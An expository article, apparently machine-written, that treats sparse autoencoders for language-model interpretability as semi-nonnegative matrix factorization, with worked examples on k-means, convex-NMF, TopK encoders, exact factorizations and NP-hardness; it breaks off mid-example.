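# Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization as a model of sparse autoencoders

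## Signed directions, nonnegative coefficients and sparse autoencoders

Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (semi-NMF) approximates a matrix of positive and negative numbers by the product of a dictionary, whose entries can have either sign, and a matrix of nonnegative coefficients. It grew out of work on clustering. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014) lists motion segmentation, image super-resolution and the unmixing of hyperspectral images among its uses.

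A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, most often a language model, in the hope of breaking each state into a few parts that a person can understand. Its output has the semi-NMF form, with a constant vector added and a requirement that most coefficients be zero. Results about semi-NMF are therefore relevant to SAEs, although these two additions sometimes change the results.

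### Activation vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At every layer, a transformer computes an activation vector $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, for each token. In GPT-2 Small, $d$ is 768. To study a layer, researchers run the model on a large body of text and store $n$ of the layer's activation vectors as the columns of a $d$-by-$n$ data matrix $X$.

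The entries of $x$ generally have both signs because of the way a transformer builds the vector. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the step from layer $\ell$ to the next, for the token at position $t$, as

$$r_{\ell+1}(t) = r_\ell(t) + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(r_\ell)_t + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(r_\ell(t)).$$

Here $r$ is the residual stream, a running total that all the layers share. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP processes each token separately. The formula is schematic and omits normalization. Both blocks end in linear maps whose weights can be positive or negative, so their outputs can raise or lower any entry of $r$, including to below zero.

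The working hypothesis behind SAEs is that $x$ is roughly a weighted sum of directions, one for each feature the network represents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples of features. A network may represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so reading off one feature picks up some of the others.

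### One product, many factorizations

Semi-NMF looks for a $d$-by-$m$ dictionary $D$ and an $m$-by-$n$ code matrix $Z$ that solve

$$\min_{D,\,Z}\ \|X - DZ\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to } Z \ge 0,$$

where the squared Frobenius norm adds up the squares of all the entries. Each column of $D$ is a direction. Each column of $Z$ is the code $z$ of one activation vector, that is, the $m$ coefficients in $x \approx z_1 d_1 + \dots + z_m d_m$. A *latent* is one coordinate of the code together with its direction.

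Without the sign constraint, a good fit says very little about the factors. For any invertible $m$-by-$m$ matrix $A$,

$$DZ = (DA^{-1})(AZ),$$

so the dictionary $DA^{-1}$ with the codes $AZ$ has exactly the same error as $D$ with $Z$. A small case makes this concrete. Let the directions be $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and let the data vector be $(2, 1)$, whose code is $(1.25, 1.25)$. For $A$, take the rotation

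$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The directions become $(1.08, 0.64)$ and $(-0.44, 0.48)$, the code becomes $(1.75, -0.25)$, and the sum is still $(2, 1)$. Since $A$ has $m^2$ entries, a factorization with a thousand latents has a million free parameters that do not affect the error.

However, the rotated code contains a negative coefficient, which semi-NMF does not allow. A matrix $A$ is admissible only if every entry of $AZ$ is nonnegative, so a data set with many varied columns can rule out many matrices. The set of admissible matrices depends on how the codes are spread out.

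The constraints also mark semi-NMF off from its better-known relatives.

| Method | Data | Dictionary | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular value decomposition | any sign | any sign | any sign |
| Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) | nonnegative | nonnegative | nonnegative |
| Semi-NMF | any sign | any sign | nonnegative |
| Dictionary learning | any sign | any sign | any sign, mostly zero |
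| Sparse autoencoder | any sign | any sign, plus an offset | nonnegative, mostly zero |

The singular value decomposition gives the best possible fit for a given $m$. It selects one factorization by requiring orthogonal directions, but that requirement is a convention and is not evidence of how the network arranges its features. Its close relative, principal component analysis, also returns at most $d$ directions, as Shi and colleagues point out, so it cannot give each feature its own direction under superposition. NMF cannot reproduce negative data. According to *A Review of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Methods for Clustering* (2015), Ding and colleagues introduced semi-NMF by relaxing that restriction. Classical dictionary learning allows negative values and relies on sparsity. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) warn that its theory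 does not apply directly to SAEs, partly because its codes can be negative.

### A pass through a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes the code from the activation vector, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from the code:

$$a = W(x - b) + c, \qquad z = \sigma(a), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b.$$

The matrix $W$ is $m$-by-$d$, the vector $c$ holds one bias per latent, and the activation function $\sigma$ turns the pre-activations $a$ into a code. The offset $b$ is the decoder's output when every coefficient is zero. Some designs learn a separate offset for the encoder or fold the encoder's offset into $c$.

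Three activation functions matter here. For latent $i$,

- ReLU: $z_i = \max(a_i, 0)$;
- JumpReLU: $z_i = a_i$ if $a_i > \theta_i$, and $0$ otherwise, with a learned threshold $\theta_i > 0$;
- TopK: $z_i = \max(a_i, 0)$ if $a_i$ is among the $k$ largest pre-activations, and $0$ otherwise.

All three give nonnegative codes, and each solves a small penalized fitting problem. Some authors define TopK without the cut at zero, which changes the result only when fewer than $k$ pre-activations are positive.

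Now let $d = 2$ and $m = 3$. The first two directions are still $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the third is $d_3 = (0, -1)$, and the offset is $b = (-1, -2)$. The input is $x = (1, -1)$, so $x - b = (2, 1)$. Let the rows of $W$ equal the three directions, which gives scores of $2$, $2$ and $-1$, and let the biases be $-0.8$, $-1$ and $-0.5$. The pre-activations are $(1.2, 1.0, -1.5)$, and ReLU turns them into the code $z = (1.2, 1.0, 0)$. TopK with $k = 1$ would keep only the $1.2$.

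The *support* of a code is the set of its nonzero latents, here those with directions $d_1$ and $d_2$. The term can also refer to the support of a latent, which is the set of inputs on which that latent is nonzero. L0 is the number of nonzero coefficients in a code, and L1 is the sum of their absolute values. For this code, L0 is 2 and L1 is 2.2.

The decoder returns $1.2\,(1, 0) + 1.0\,(0.6, 0.8) + (-1, -2) = (0.8, -1.2)$. That misses $x$ by 0.2 in each entry, a squared error of 0.08. A common loss adds a multiple of L1,

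$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

and with $\lambda = 0.1$ it comes to $0.08 + 0.22 = 0.30$. Training adjusts $W$, $c$, $D$ and $b$ to lower the average loss over a large number of activation vectors.

Dictionaries used in practice are far larger. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small with 3,072 to 24,576 latents, or 4 to 32 directions per dimension of the data. They allowed 16, 32 or 64 latents to be active on a typical token.

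In the small example, the code $(1.25, 1.25, 0)$ would have rebuilt $x$ exactly at a loss of 0.25. The encoder missed it, because one simple formula has to produce the codes of all inputs and cannot search for the best code each time. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, removes the encoder and studies the idealized problem

$$\min_{D,\,b,\,Z}\ \mathbb{E}_i\left[\|Dz^{[i]} + b - x^{[i]}\|^2 + 2\lambda\|z^{[i]}\|_1\right] \quad \text{subject to } z^{[i]} \ge 0,\ \|d_j\| = 1,$$

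where $\mathbb{E}_i$ is the average over the data. Take away the offset, the penalty and the fixed length of the directions, and semi-NMF is what remains. Dorrell regards the nonnegativity as a common but non-essential choice, which expresses the idea that a component should contribute in one direction only.

### Cones

The *cone* of a set of directions is the set of all their nonnegative combinations. In the plane, the cone of a single direction is a ray. The cone of $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ is the wedge between their rays, about 53 degrees wide, and adding $(0, -1)$ widens it to about 143 degrees. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe SAE reconstructions in terms of such cones. An offset $b$ moves the tip of the cone from zero to $b$.

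Two directions would be enough to reach every point in the plane if the coefficients could be negative. With nonnegative coefficients, a target one unit to the left of $b$ lies outside the cone of all three directions, and the nearest reconstruction is $b$ itself, with every latent off. Reaching the target would require another direction, pointing left.

If L0 is limited to 1, the SAE can reach only three rays of the cone. With a limit of 2, it can also reach the wedges between pairs of rays, and these wedges can overlap. For example, the point $(2, 1)$, measured from $b$, can be reconstructed from either $(1.25, 1.25, 0)$ or, up to rounding, $(0, 3.33, 1.67)$. Both codes have an L0 of 2, but the first has an L1 of 2.5 and the second an L1 of 5. An L1 penalty can therefore favor one code over another with the same L0, and nonnegativity alone does not guarantee a unique code even when the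 dictionary is fixed.

### Trivial ambiguities

A nonnegative factorization remains valid if we reorder the latents, or multiply a direction by a positive number and divide its coefficient by the same number. These *trivial ambiguities* correspond to mixing matrices $A$ that permute the latents and rescale them by positive factors. They are mostly harmless, since a latent keeps its meaning under a new index or in new units. Signed codes also allow flipping the signs of a direction and its coefficient together, so the definition of identifiability in Nelson and colleagues permits sign flips. Nonnegative codes rule out sign flips for any latent that is ever active.

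*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that rescaling causes trouble in training, because an optimizer could use it to shrink the L1 penalty without making the coefficients sparser. In the example, doubling the directions and halving their coefficients cuts L1 from 2.2 to 1.1, while the reconstruction and L0 stay the same. The usual remedy is to fix every column of $D$ at length one. Another is to weight each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its direction. Dorrell shows that the two remedies have the same solutions up to scaling.

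L0 does not change under rescaling, so it is the more natural measure of sparsity. However, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot optimize it directly. L1 has a usable gradient but also penalizes large coefficients, so the SAE tends to underestimate the strength of features. JumpReLU SAEs instead train on L0 with an approximate gradient, and TopK SAEs cap L0 by construction.

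### Reading latents one at a time

Any of the equally good dictionaries would do for compressing data, but interpretability researchers also treat single latents as features of the model. They collect the inputs on which a latent is most active and infer a concept from what those inputs share, a step for which Barez and colleagues describe automated pipelines. They also intervene on the model's activations. In Zhao's terms, an ablation sets one coefficient to zero, and steering adds a multiple of one direction to the activation vector. Both interpretation and intervention depend on the individual columns of $D$, but reconstruction quality constrains only the product of $D$ and the coefficients.

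Setting the first coefficient to zero in the factorization of $(2, 1)$ leaves $(0.75, 1)$ with the original directions and $(0.11, -0.12)$ with the rotated directions. Two experimenters with perfect fits would therefore get different results from what looks like the same ablation.

Nelson and colleagues argue that separate training runs of an SAE on the same data are likely to give different dictionaries and codes, and they call identifiability a "bare minimum" for uses such as steering and oversight. This seems right, since two runs that disagree by more than a trivial ambiguity cannot both have found the one true set of features. Agreement would not show that they had found it, however, because a training objective could impose the same distortion every time. Bhalla and colleagues interpret disagreement more charitably. Where a concept lies along a curved surface in activation space, several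 sets of directions can cover that surface equally well, and different runs may arrive at different ones. Disagreement may therefore not mean that the SAE has failed, but this explanation does little to help someone interpret a single latent.

The question is how much of the freedom to mix $D$ and $Z$ a sparse autoencoder's nonnegative codes remove. Trained dictionaries should show what happens to any freedom that remains.

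## From k-means clustering to semi-NMF

Clustering produces the most restricted nonnegative codes. Each data point has a single nonzero coefficient, which leaves almost no freedom to mix the latents. *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) derives semi-NMF by relaxing the constraints on these codes. Dropping each constraint improves the fit and restores some of the freedom to mix the latents.

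### k-means as a factorization

K-means divides $n$ data points into $m$ clusters and represents each point by the mean of its cluster, the centroid. (We use $m$ because $k$ already stands for the number of active latents in TopK.) The goal is to minimize the total squared distance between the points and their centroids. The usual algorithm assigns each point to the nearest centroid, recomputes the means, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

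To write k-means as a factorization, let the centroids be the columns of $D$, and let column $j$ of $Z$ have a 1 in the row of the cluster that contains point $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Column $j$ of $DZ$ is then the centroid of that cluster, and the total squared distance from the points to their centroids equals $\|X - DZ\|_F^2$. So k-means is the semi-NMF problem with the extra condition that every column of $Z$ has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1.

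Consider the points $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(2,2)$ with two clusters. If $(2,0)$ and $(2,2)$ share a cluster, the factorization is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with a squared error of 2. Grouping $(0,2)$ with $(2,2)$ also costs 2, and grouping $(2,0)$ with $(0,2)$ costs 4, so k-means cannot do better than 2.

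For any fixed $Z$ whose rows are linearly independent, least squares gives the best dictionary as

$$D = XZ^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1}.$$

With k-means codes, $XZ^\top$ adds up the points in each cluster and $ZZ^\top$ is a diagonal matrix of cluster sizes, so the formula returns the cluster means. Each column of $AZ$ must also contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so if no cluster is empty, the mixing matrix $A$ can only reorder the clusters.

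### Orthogonal rows

No point belongs to two clusters, so any two rows of a k-means code matrix are orthogonal. Dividing each row by the square root of its cluster's size, and multiplying the centroid by the same number, leaves the product unchanged and gives

$$ZZ^\top = I, \qquad Z \ge 0.$$

Together these conditions allow at most one positive entry per column. The inner product of two nonnegative rows is a sum of nonnegative terms, so it is zero only if the rows are never positive in the same column.

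Semi-NMF with these conditions is not quite equivalent to k-means, although Trigeorgis, Bousmalis and colleagues (2015) state that it is in *A deep matrix factorization method for learning attribute representations*. Nothing forces the nonzero entries within a row to be equal, as Pompili, Gillis and colleagues (2012) point out in *Two Algorithms for Orthogonal Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with Application to Clustering*. For example, if the points $(1,0)$ and $(3,0)$ form a single cluster, the k-means centroid is $(2,0)$, with an error of 2. With a free coefficient for each point, the direction $(1,0)$ fits both exactly, with coefficients 1 and 3.

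For nonnegative data, Pompili and colleagues prove that the orthogonal problem groups points by their angle to a direction and gives long vectors more weight. They argue that this suits documents because the word counts of two texts on the same topic are roughly proportional, whatever the texts' lengths. In the three-point example, allowing one free coefficient per point lowers the best error from 2 to about 1.53.

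Orthonormal rows also connect clustering to the singular value decomposition. The best dictionary is now $XZ^\top$, and the error becomes

$$\|X\|_F^2 - \mathrm{tr}(Z X^\top X Z^\top).$$

Ding (2005), in *PCA & Matrix Factorizations for Learning*, had already written k-means as maximizing such a trace over orthonormal nonnegative codes. If the codes must still be orthonormal but can be negative, the leading singular vectors of the data maximize the trace, which leads to the singular value decomposition. Semi-NMF instead keeps the codes nonnegative and drops the orthogonality constraint.

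### Membership by degrees

Once the rows of $Z$ can overlap, a point can belong to several clusters, and to each by a different amount. The three points then have an exact factorization:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The point $(2,2)$ can now be written as the sum of the other two, so it no longer needs its own cluster or a compromise centroid. Coding by nonnegative combinations is older than the name semi-NMF. In *Unsupervised Learning by Convex and Conic Coding*, Lee and Seung (1996) trained encoders to find the nonnegative combination of basis vectors closest to an input. They compared these encoders on handwritten digits with vector quantization, which, like k-means, replaces each input with a single stored vector.

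The directions are no longer averages, however. The latent with direction $(2,0)$ is active on $(2,0)$ and $(2,2)$, whose mean is $(2,1)$. The least-squares formula explains the difference. Here $ZZ^\top$ has 2s on the diagonal and 1s off it, so its inverse contains negative entries, and the first direction works out as

$$d_1 = \tfrac{2}{3}(2,0) - \tfrac{1}{3}(0,2) + \tfrac{1}{3}(2,2) = (2,0).$$

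The formula subtracts part of a point on which the latent is off, to cancel what the other latent contributes to $(2,2)$. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* and Trigeorgis and colleagues nevertheless describe the directions as cluster centroids and the codes as membership indicators. This description is reasonable when clusters barely overlap but misleading when they overlap a lot.

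A direction can also lie well away from every data point. The directions $(3,-1)$ and $(-1,3)$ also fit the three points exactly, with the codes $(0.75, 0.25)$, $(0.25, 0.75)$ and $(1,1)$. Each of these directions has a negative entry, although the data have none. Only the trivial ambiguities were possible when each point had one positive coefficient, but overlapping codes also allow directions to be replaced by linear combinations of one another.

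Ding and colleagues show the same effect in a small example with seven points in five dimensions. K-means puts the first three points in one cluster and the last four in another. Assigning each point to the latent with its larger semi-NMF coefficient gives the same two clusters. But some of these assignments are weak. The fourth point, for example, has a coefficient of 1.03 on its own latent and 0.77 on the other. When all columns are rescaled to length one, the distance between the semi-NMF dictionary and the matrix of centroids is 0.53. They also generated four data sets in the plane, each with three clusters, and the semi-NMF directions tended to lie far from the centroids.

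The codes were also dense. On seven real data sets, 82 to 99.9 percent of the semi-NMF coefficients were nonzero after Ding and colleagues set negligible values to zero. In the GPT-2 SAEs of Bussmann and colleagues, at most about 2 percent of the latents are active on a typical token. Nonnegativity by itself does little to produce zeros. *A Review of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Methods for Clustering* describes dense codes as undesirable if the goal is interpretable clusters, since they represent a point as a blend of several centroids.

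Dense codes can still be good for clustering. Ding and colleagues report higher accuracy for semi-NMF than for k-means on all seven data sets, measured against known class labels. The k-means figure of 0.42 on Ionosphere looks wrong, because that data set has two classes and the better of the two ways to match clusters to classes always gets at least half the points right. The document collections are a safer comparison, and there semi-NMF scored 0.49 against 0.44 for k-means on Reuters news articles and 0.56 against 0.43 on a collection called URCS.

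A simpler way to handle negative data is to add a constant that makes every entry nonnegative. When Ding and colleagues tried this on the Wave data set, the accuracy of semi-NMF fell from 0.590 to 0.503, about the same as k-means. Their paper also gives update rules for computing the factors, starting from a k-means solution.

### Convex-NMF

Ding and colleagues proposed convex-NMF to bring the directions back to the data. It requires every direction to be a weighted average of data points, so the factorization becomes

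$$X \approx DZ, \qquad D = XW, \qquad W \ge 0,\ Z \ge 0,$$

where $W$ has one row per data point and one column per latent. For a true average, the weights in each column of $W$ must add up to one. Rescaling can always arrange this without changing the product, so the algorithm only has to keep them nonnegative.

In the three-point example, convex-NMF rules out $(3,-1)$ and $(-1,3)$, because every nonnegative combination of the data lies between the rays through $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. An exact fit with two directions must use those two rays, so only the trivial ambiguities remain.

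The constraint makes a direction easier to interpret, because a researcher can list the data points with the largest weights and see what the direction consists of. This is not possible for a semi-NMF direction that depends on subtracting some points from others. In the five-dimensional example, the convex-NMF dictionary was only 0.08 from the centroids, but it fit the data somewhat worse than semi-NMF, with a residual of 0.309 against 0.279. The semi-NMF residual nearly matched that of the singular value decomposition.

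Convex-NMF codes were also sparser, with 49 to 64 percent of the coefficients nonzero on the real data sets. To explain this, Ding and colleagues argue that if all data points had equal length and were at right angles to one another, the best solution would select $m$ of the points and use each as a direction. Selecting points is optimal in that case, but other solutions can be just as good. For two such points and a single direction, the average of the points gives the same error as either point alone. The evidence for sparsity is therefore mainly experimental.

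Staying close to the data is a drawback when features never occur alone. Suppose the true directions are the two axes, but the data contain only the mixtures $(2,1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(2,2)$. Convex-NMF can fit these points exactly with $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, but it cannot return the axes. Semi-NMF allows the axes, but its objective does not favor them. Convex-NMF also needs a weight for every pair of data point and latent, so millions of activation vectors require millions of weights per latent. Researchers have since tied dictionaries to data points in vision models.

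### From one active latent to many

TopK codes lie between k-means codes and semi-NMF codes. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) introduced the TopK activation as a network's only nonlinearity. Many earlier sparse autoencoders relied on penalties, which could make a latent activate rarely across the training data without guaranteeing a sparse code for each input.

Leaving the offset aside, the methods form a scale:

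| Nonzero entries in each code | Method | What $m$ directions can reach | How a direction relates to its members |
|---|---|---|---|
| one, equal to 1 | k-means | $m$ points | their mean |
| at most one, any positive size | TopK with $k = 1$ | $m$ rays | a weighted mean, up to length |
| at most $k$, any positive size | TopK | the cones of all sets of $k$ directions | can involve subtracting other points |
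| any number, any positive size | semi-NMF | the cone of all $m$ directions | can involve subtracting other points |

The members of a latent are the inputs on which it is active, and the last column assumes that the dictionary is the least-squares best for its codes. At $k = 1$, the matrix $ZZ^\top$ is still diagonal, so a direction is a positive combination of its members, with more weight on points with larger coefficients. The cluster interpretation still holds, except that the coefficients no longer all have the same size. When $k \geq 2$, latents can be active together, so $ZZ^\top$ can have nonzero off-diagonal entries and some weights can be negative. The average of a latent's members may then be quite different from its direction. Semi-NMF does not limit how many latents can be active together, so nearly every point can be a member of every cluster.

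Sparse autoencoders have an encoder as well, and it too resembles k-means. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, show that a TopK encoder divides the input space in a way that generalizes the division into nearest centroids. For $k = 1$ this takes one line. Let $w_i$ be row $i$ of the encoder matrix and write the pre-activation as $a_i = w_i^\top x + c_i$, with the offset folded into $c_i$. Then

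$$\|x - w_i\|^2 - \left(2c_i + \|w_i\|^2\right) = \|x\|^2 - 2a_i.$$

The latent with the largest pre-activation is the one whose $w_i$ is nearest to $x$, after a correction that can differ between latents. If the correction is the same for every latent, choosing the largest pre-activation partitions the inputs exactly as k-means does with centroids $w_i$.

An SAE can also approximate k-means codes arbitrarily well. Let the decoder directions be the centroids $d_i$, and set $w_i = \varepsilon d_i$ and $c_i = 1 - \varepsilon\|d_i\|^2/2$ for a small positive $\varepsilon$. The centroid nearest the input then has the largest pre-activation, which is close to 1.

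For larger $k$, every set of $k$ latents can have its own region, within which the reconstruction is a linear function of the input plus a constant. With 100 latents, there can be up to 100 regions at $k = 1$ and up to 4,950 at $k = 2$. Budd and colleagues compare this with an autoencoder whose mean and principal axes can be set separately in each region. It fits at least as well for the same regions and the same number of coefficients. In a test on 100 points in the plane, drawn from three clusters, TopK SAEs had a lower error than k-means but a higher error than k-means with one principal axis per cluster.

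The more accurate autoencoder is harder to interpret because its first coefficient refers to a different axis in each region. An SAE uses the same $m$ directions everywhere, so a latent keeps its direction whichever other latents are active. Each direction therefore has to fit many groups of inputs and may not resemble the average of any of them.

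## Computing a semi-NMF: exact solutions, hardness and algorithms

An exact semi-NMF is easy to compute, and it needs at most one more direction than a factorization whose codes can have any sign. Finding the best approximation with fewer directions is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Gillis and Kumar prove both results in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* and compare several ways of computing approximate solutions.

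### One extra direction

Suppose that $X$ has rank $r$. Then $r$ directions fit it exactly if the coefficients can be negative. Write this factorization as $X = UV$, where the columns of $U$ are the directions and $V$ holds codes of any sign. A simple way to get rid of the negative coefficients is to split $V$ into $V^+ - V^-$, where both parts are nonnegative, and to attach the second part to reversed copies of the directions:

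$$X = \begin{pmatrix} U & -U \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} V^+ \\ V^- \end{pmatrix}.$$

This doubles the number of directions. Gillis and Kumar show that a single extra direction is enough. Keep $u_1, \dots, u_r$ and add

$$u_{r+1} = -(u_1 + \dots + u_r).$$

The $r+1$ directions now sum to zero, so adding the same number to all $r+1$ coefficients does not change the reconstruction. For each data vector, we start from the coefficients $(v_1, \dots, v_r, 0)$ and increase them all equally until the smallest is zero.

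For example, the companion of the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ is $(-1,-1)$. The vector $(2,-3)$ can be written with the coefficients $(2,-3,0)$ on these three directions. Adding 3 to each coefficient gives $(5,0,3)$, and $5\,(1,0) + 3\,(-1,-1)$ is still $(2,-3)$.

The *semi-nonnegative rank* of $X$ is the smallest number of directions in an exact semi-NMF of $X$. By this construction, it is either $r$ or $r+1$.

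Nonnegativity therefore restricts the fit very little unless the codes must also be sparse. For GPT-2 Small, 769 directions can reconstruct any number of 768-dimensional activation vectors exactly. The SAEs that Bussmann and colleagues trained on that model all had far more directions, so their reconstruction error must come from the limit on active latents, the encoder or imperfect training, not from the sign constraint alone. The exact codes are useless for interpretation, however, because typically 768 of the 769 latents are active on each token, compared with a few dozen in those SAEs.

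### The half-space test

Some data sets do not need the extra direction. Gillis and Kumar prove that $r$ directions are enough exactly when all the nonzero data vectors lie strictly on one side of some hyperplane through the origin. In symbols, there must be a vector $y$ with

$$y^\top x_j > 0 \quad \text{for every nonzero column } x_j.$$

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose $X = DZ$ with $r$ directions and nonnegative codes. The directions must be linearly independent, so some $y$ satisfies $y^\top d_i = 1$ for every $i$. Then $y^\top x_j$ is the sum of the coefficients of $x_j$, which is positive unless $x_j$ is zero.

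The following matrix fails the test:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of this matrix sum to zero, so the three numbers $y^\top x_j$ also sum to zero and cannot all be positive. The matrix has rank 2, but an exact semi-NMF needs three directions, because nonnegative combinations of the columns cover the whole plane, while those of two independent directions cover only a wedge narrower than 180 degrees.

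The proof in the other direction is a recipe for the factorization. Suppose that $y$ passes the test, and let $s$ be the vector of the positive numbers $s_j = y^\top x_j$. (Leave out any zero columns, whose codes are zero.) Since $X = UV$, we have $s^\top = w^\top V$ with $w = U^\top y$. Reverse the signs of some columns of $U$ and the matching rows of $V$ so that $w$ has no negative entries. Then add to each row of $V$ the smallest multiple of $s^\top$ that removes its negative entries:

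$$Z = V + \alpha s^\top, \qquad \alpha_i = \max\left(0,\ \max_j \frac{-V_{ij}}{s_j}\right).$$

Because $Z = (I + \alpha w^\top)V$, the dictionary $D = U(I + \alpha w^\top)^{-1}$ gives $DZ = X$. The inverse exists because $\alpha$ and $w$ are nonnegative. The published proof instead chooses the signs so that every row of $V$ has a positive entry. This does not always make $I + \alpha w^\top$ invertible, although the theorem still holds. For example, if $w = (1,-1)$ and $V$ has rows $(-4,2)$ and $(-5,1)$, the proof gives $\alpha = (4,5)$, and $I + \alpha w^\top$ has no inverse.

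Take the data vectors $(2,-1)$, $(-1,2)$ and $(1,1)$, with $U$ the identity matrix and $y = (1,1)$. Then $s = (1,1,2)$ and $\alpha = (1,1)$, and the result is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row of the code matrix has a single zero. Gillis and Kumar note that this is usual, because the recipe stops adding to a row once its last negative entry reaches zero. With 200 data vectors, each latent would normally be active on 199 of them.

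The test takes polynomial time, using linear programming to check whether the inequalities $y^\top x_j \ge 1$ have a solution. Nonnegative data always pass, with $y = (1, \dots, 1)$. Data that point in all directions fail once there are enough points. For example, $n$ random directions in the plane pass with probability $n/2^{n-1}$, which is about 4 in 100,000 for $n = 20$. The result also depends on where the origin is, which matters for SAEs because they learn an offset.

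The number of directions needed can also depend on which factor has to be nonnegative. Gillis and Kumar give the example of a matrix with columns $(-1,0,1)$, $(0,-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1,2)$. The third column is the sum of the first two, so two directions are enough. But the rows sum to zero, so the transpose fails the half-space test and needs three directions.

### The cost of nonnegative codes

With fewer directions than an exact fit requires, the singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the best approximation with unrestricted codes. Take the best such approximation with $m-1$ directions and add the extra direction. The result is a semi-NMF with $m$ directions and the same error, so

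$$E_m^{\text{SVD}} \le E_m^{\text{semi-NMF}} \le E_{m-1}^{\text{SVD}},$$

where each $E$ is the lowest squared error that $m$ or $m-1$ directions can reach or approach. The two outer terms differ by $\sigma_m^2$, the square of the $m$-th largest singular value of $X$. Requiring nonnegative codes is therefore never worse than giving up one direction. This is a small loss when there are many directions and the last singular values are small. With $m = 1$, however, the bound only says that the semi-NMF is no worse than predicting zero everywhere.

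### Why the best approximation is hard to find

The single-direction case is enough to prove hardness. The task is to minimize $\|X - dz^\top\|_F^2$ over a direction $d$ and a vector $z \ge 0$ that holds one coefficient per data point. Scaling lets us fix $\|z\| = 1$. The best direction is then $d = Xz$, and the error becomes

$$\|X\|_F^2 - z^\top X^\top X z.$$

The problem is to maximize $z^\top X^\top X z$ over nonnegative unit vectors $z$. Without the sign constraint, the solution would be the leading eigenvector of $X^\top X$.

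Gillis and Kumar connect this problem to copositivity. A symmetric matrix $C$ is copositive if $z^\top C z \ge 0$ for every nonnegative $z$. The signs of its eigenvalues do not determine whether it is copositive. For example, the matrix with rows $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$ has eigenvalue $-1$ but is copositive because all its entries are positive. Murty and Kabadi proved in 1987 that checking copositivity is co-NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would imply P = NP.

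The reduction takes three steps:

1. Given any symmetric $C$, let $\lambda$ be its largest eigenvalue. The matrix $\lambda I - C$ then has no negative eigenvalues.
2. Factor it as $\lambda I - C = X^\top X$ and use $X$ as the data matrix.
3. For any $z$ of length one, $z^\top X^\top X z = \lambda - z^\top C z$. The maximum over nonnegative $z$ is therefore at most $\lambda$ exactly when $C$ is copositive.

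An algorithm that always found the best single direction would thus also decide copositivity.

A small example gives some intuition for the difficulty. Suppose the data are the numbers 3 and $-2$, and a single latent with one direction has to fit both. If the direction is positive, the latent fits 3 exactly and is zero for $-2$, so the squared error is 4. If the direction is negative, the latent fits $-2$ exactly and is zero for 3, so the error is 9. With $n$ points in many dimensions, there can be a huge number of ways to choose the points for which the latent is zero, and the best direction depends on that choice.

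This problem does not arise when the data are nonnegative, because the leading singular vectors can then be chosen nonnegative. Rank-one NMF is therefore easy, although NMF in general is NP-hard. But when the data have mixed signs and both factors must be nonnegative, *Nonnegative Factorization and the Maximum Edge Biclique Problem* (2008) shows that the problem is NP-hard for any fixed number of directions.

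The hardness result is a worst-case result and has little bearing on overcomplete dictionaries, because the construction with one extra direction already gives zero error when $m > d$. SAE training may still be hard, but the reason would be the sparsity requirement and the encoder.

### Problems with no best solution

Sometimes there is no optimal semi-NMF to find. Gillis and Kumar give the example

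$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first two columns are opposite, so no $y$ can have a positive product with both, and an exact fit needs three directions. But two directions can come as close as we like. For any $\delta > 0$,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ \delta & \delta \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & \frac{1}{2\delta} \\ 0 & 1 & \frac{1}{2\delta} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ \delta & \delta & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

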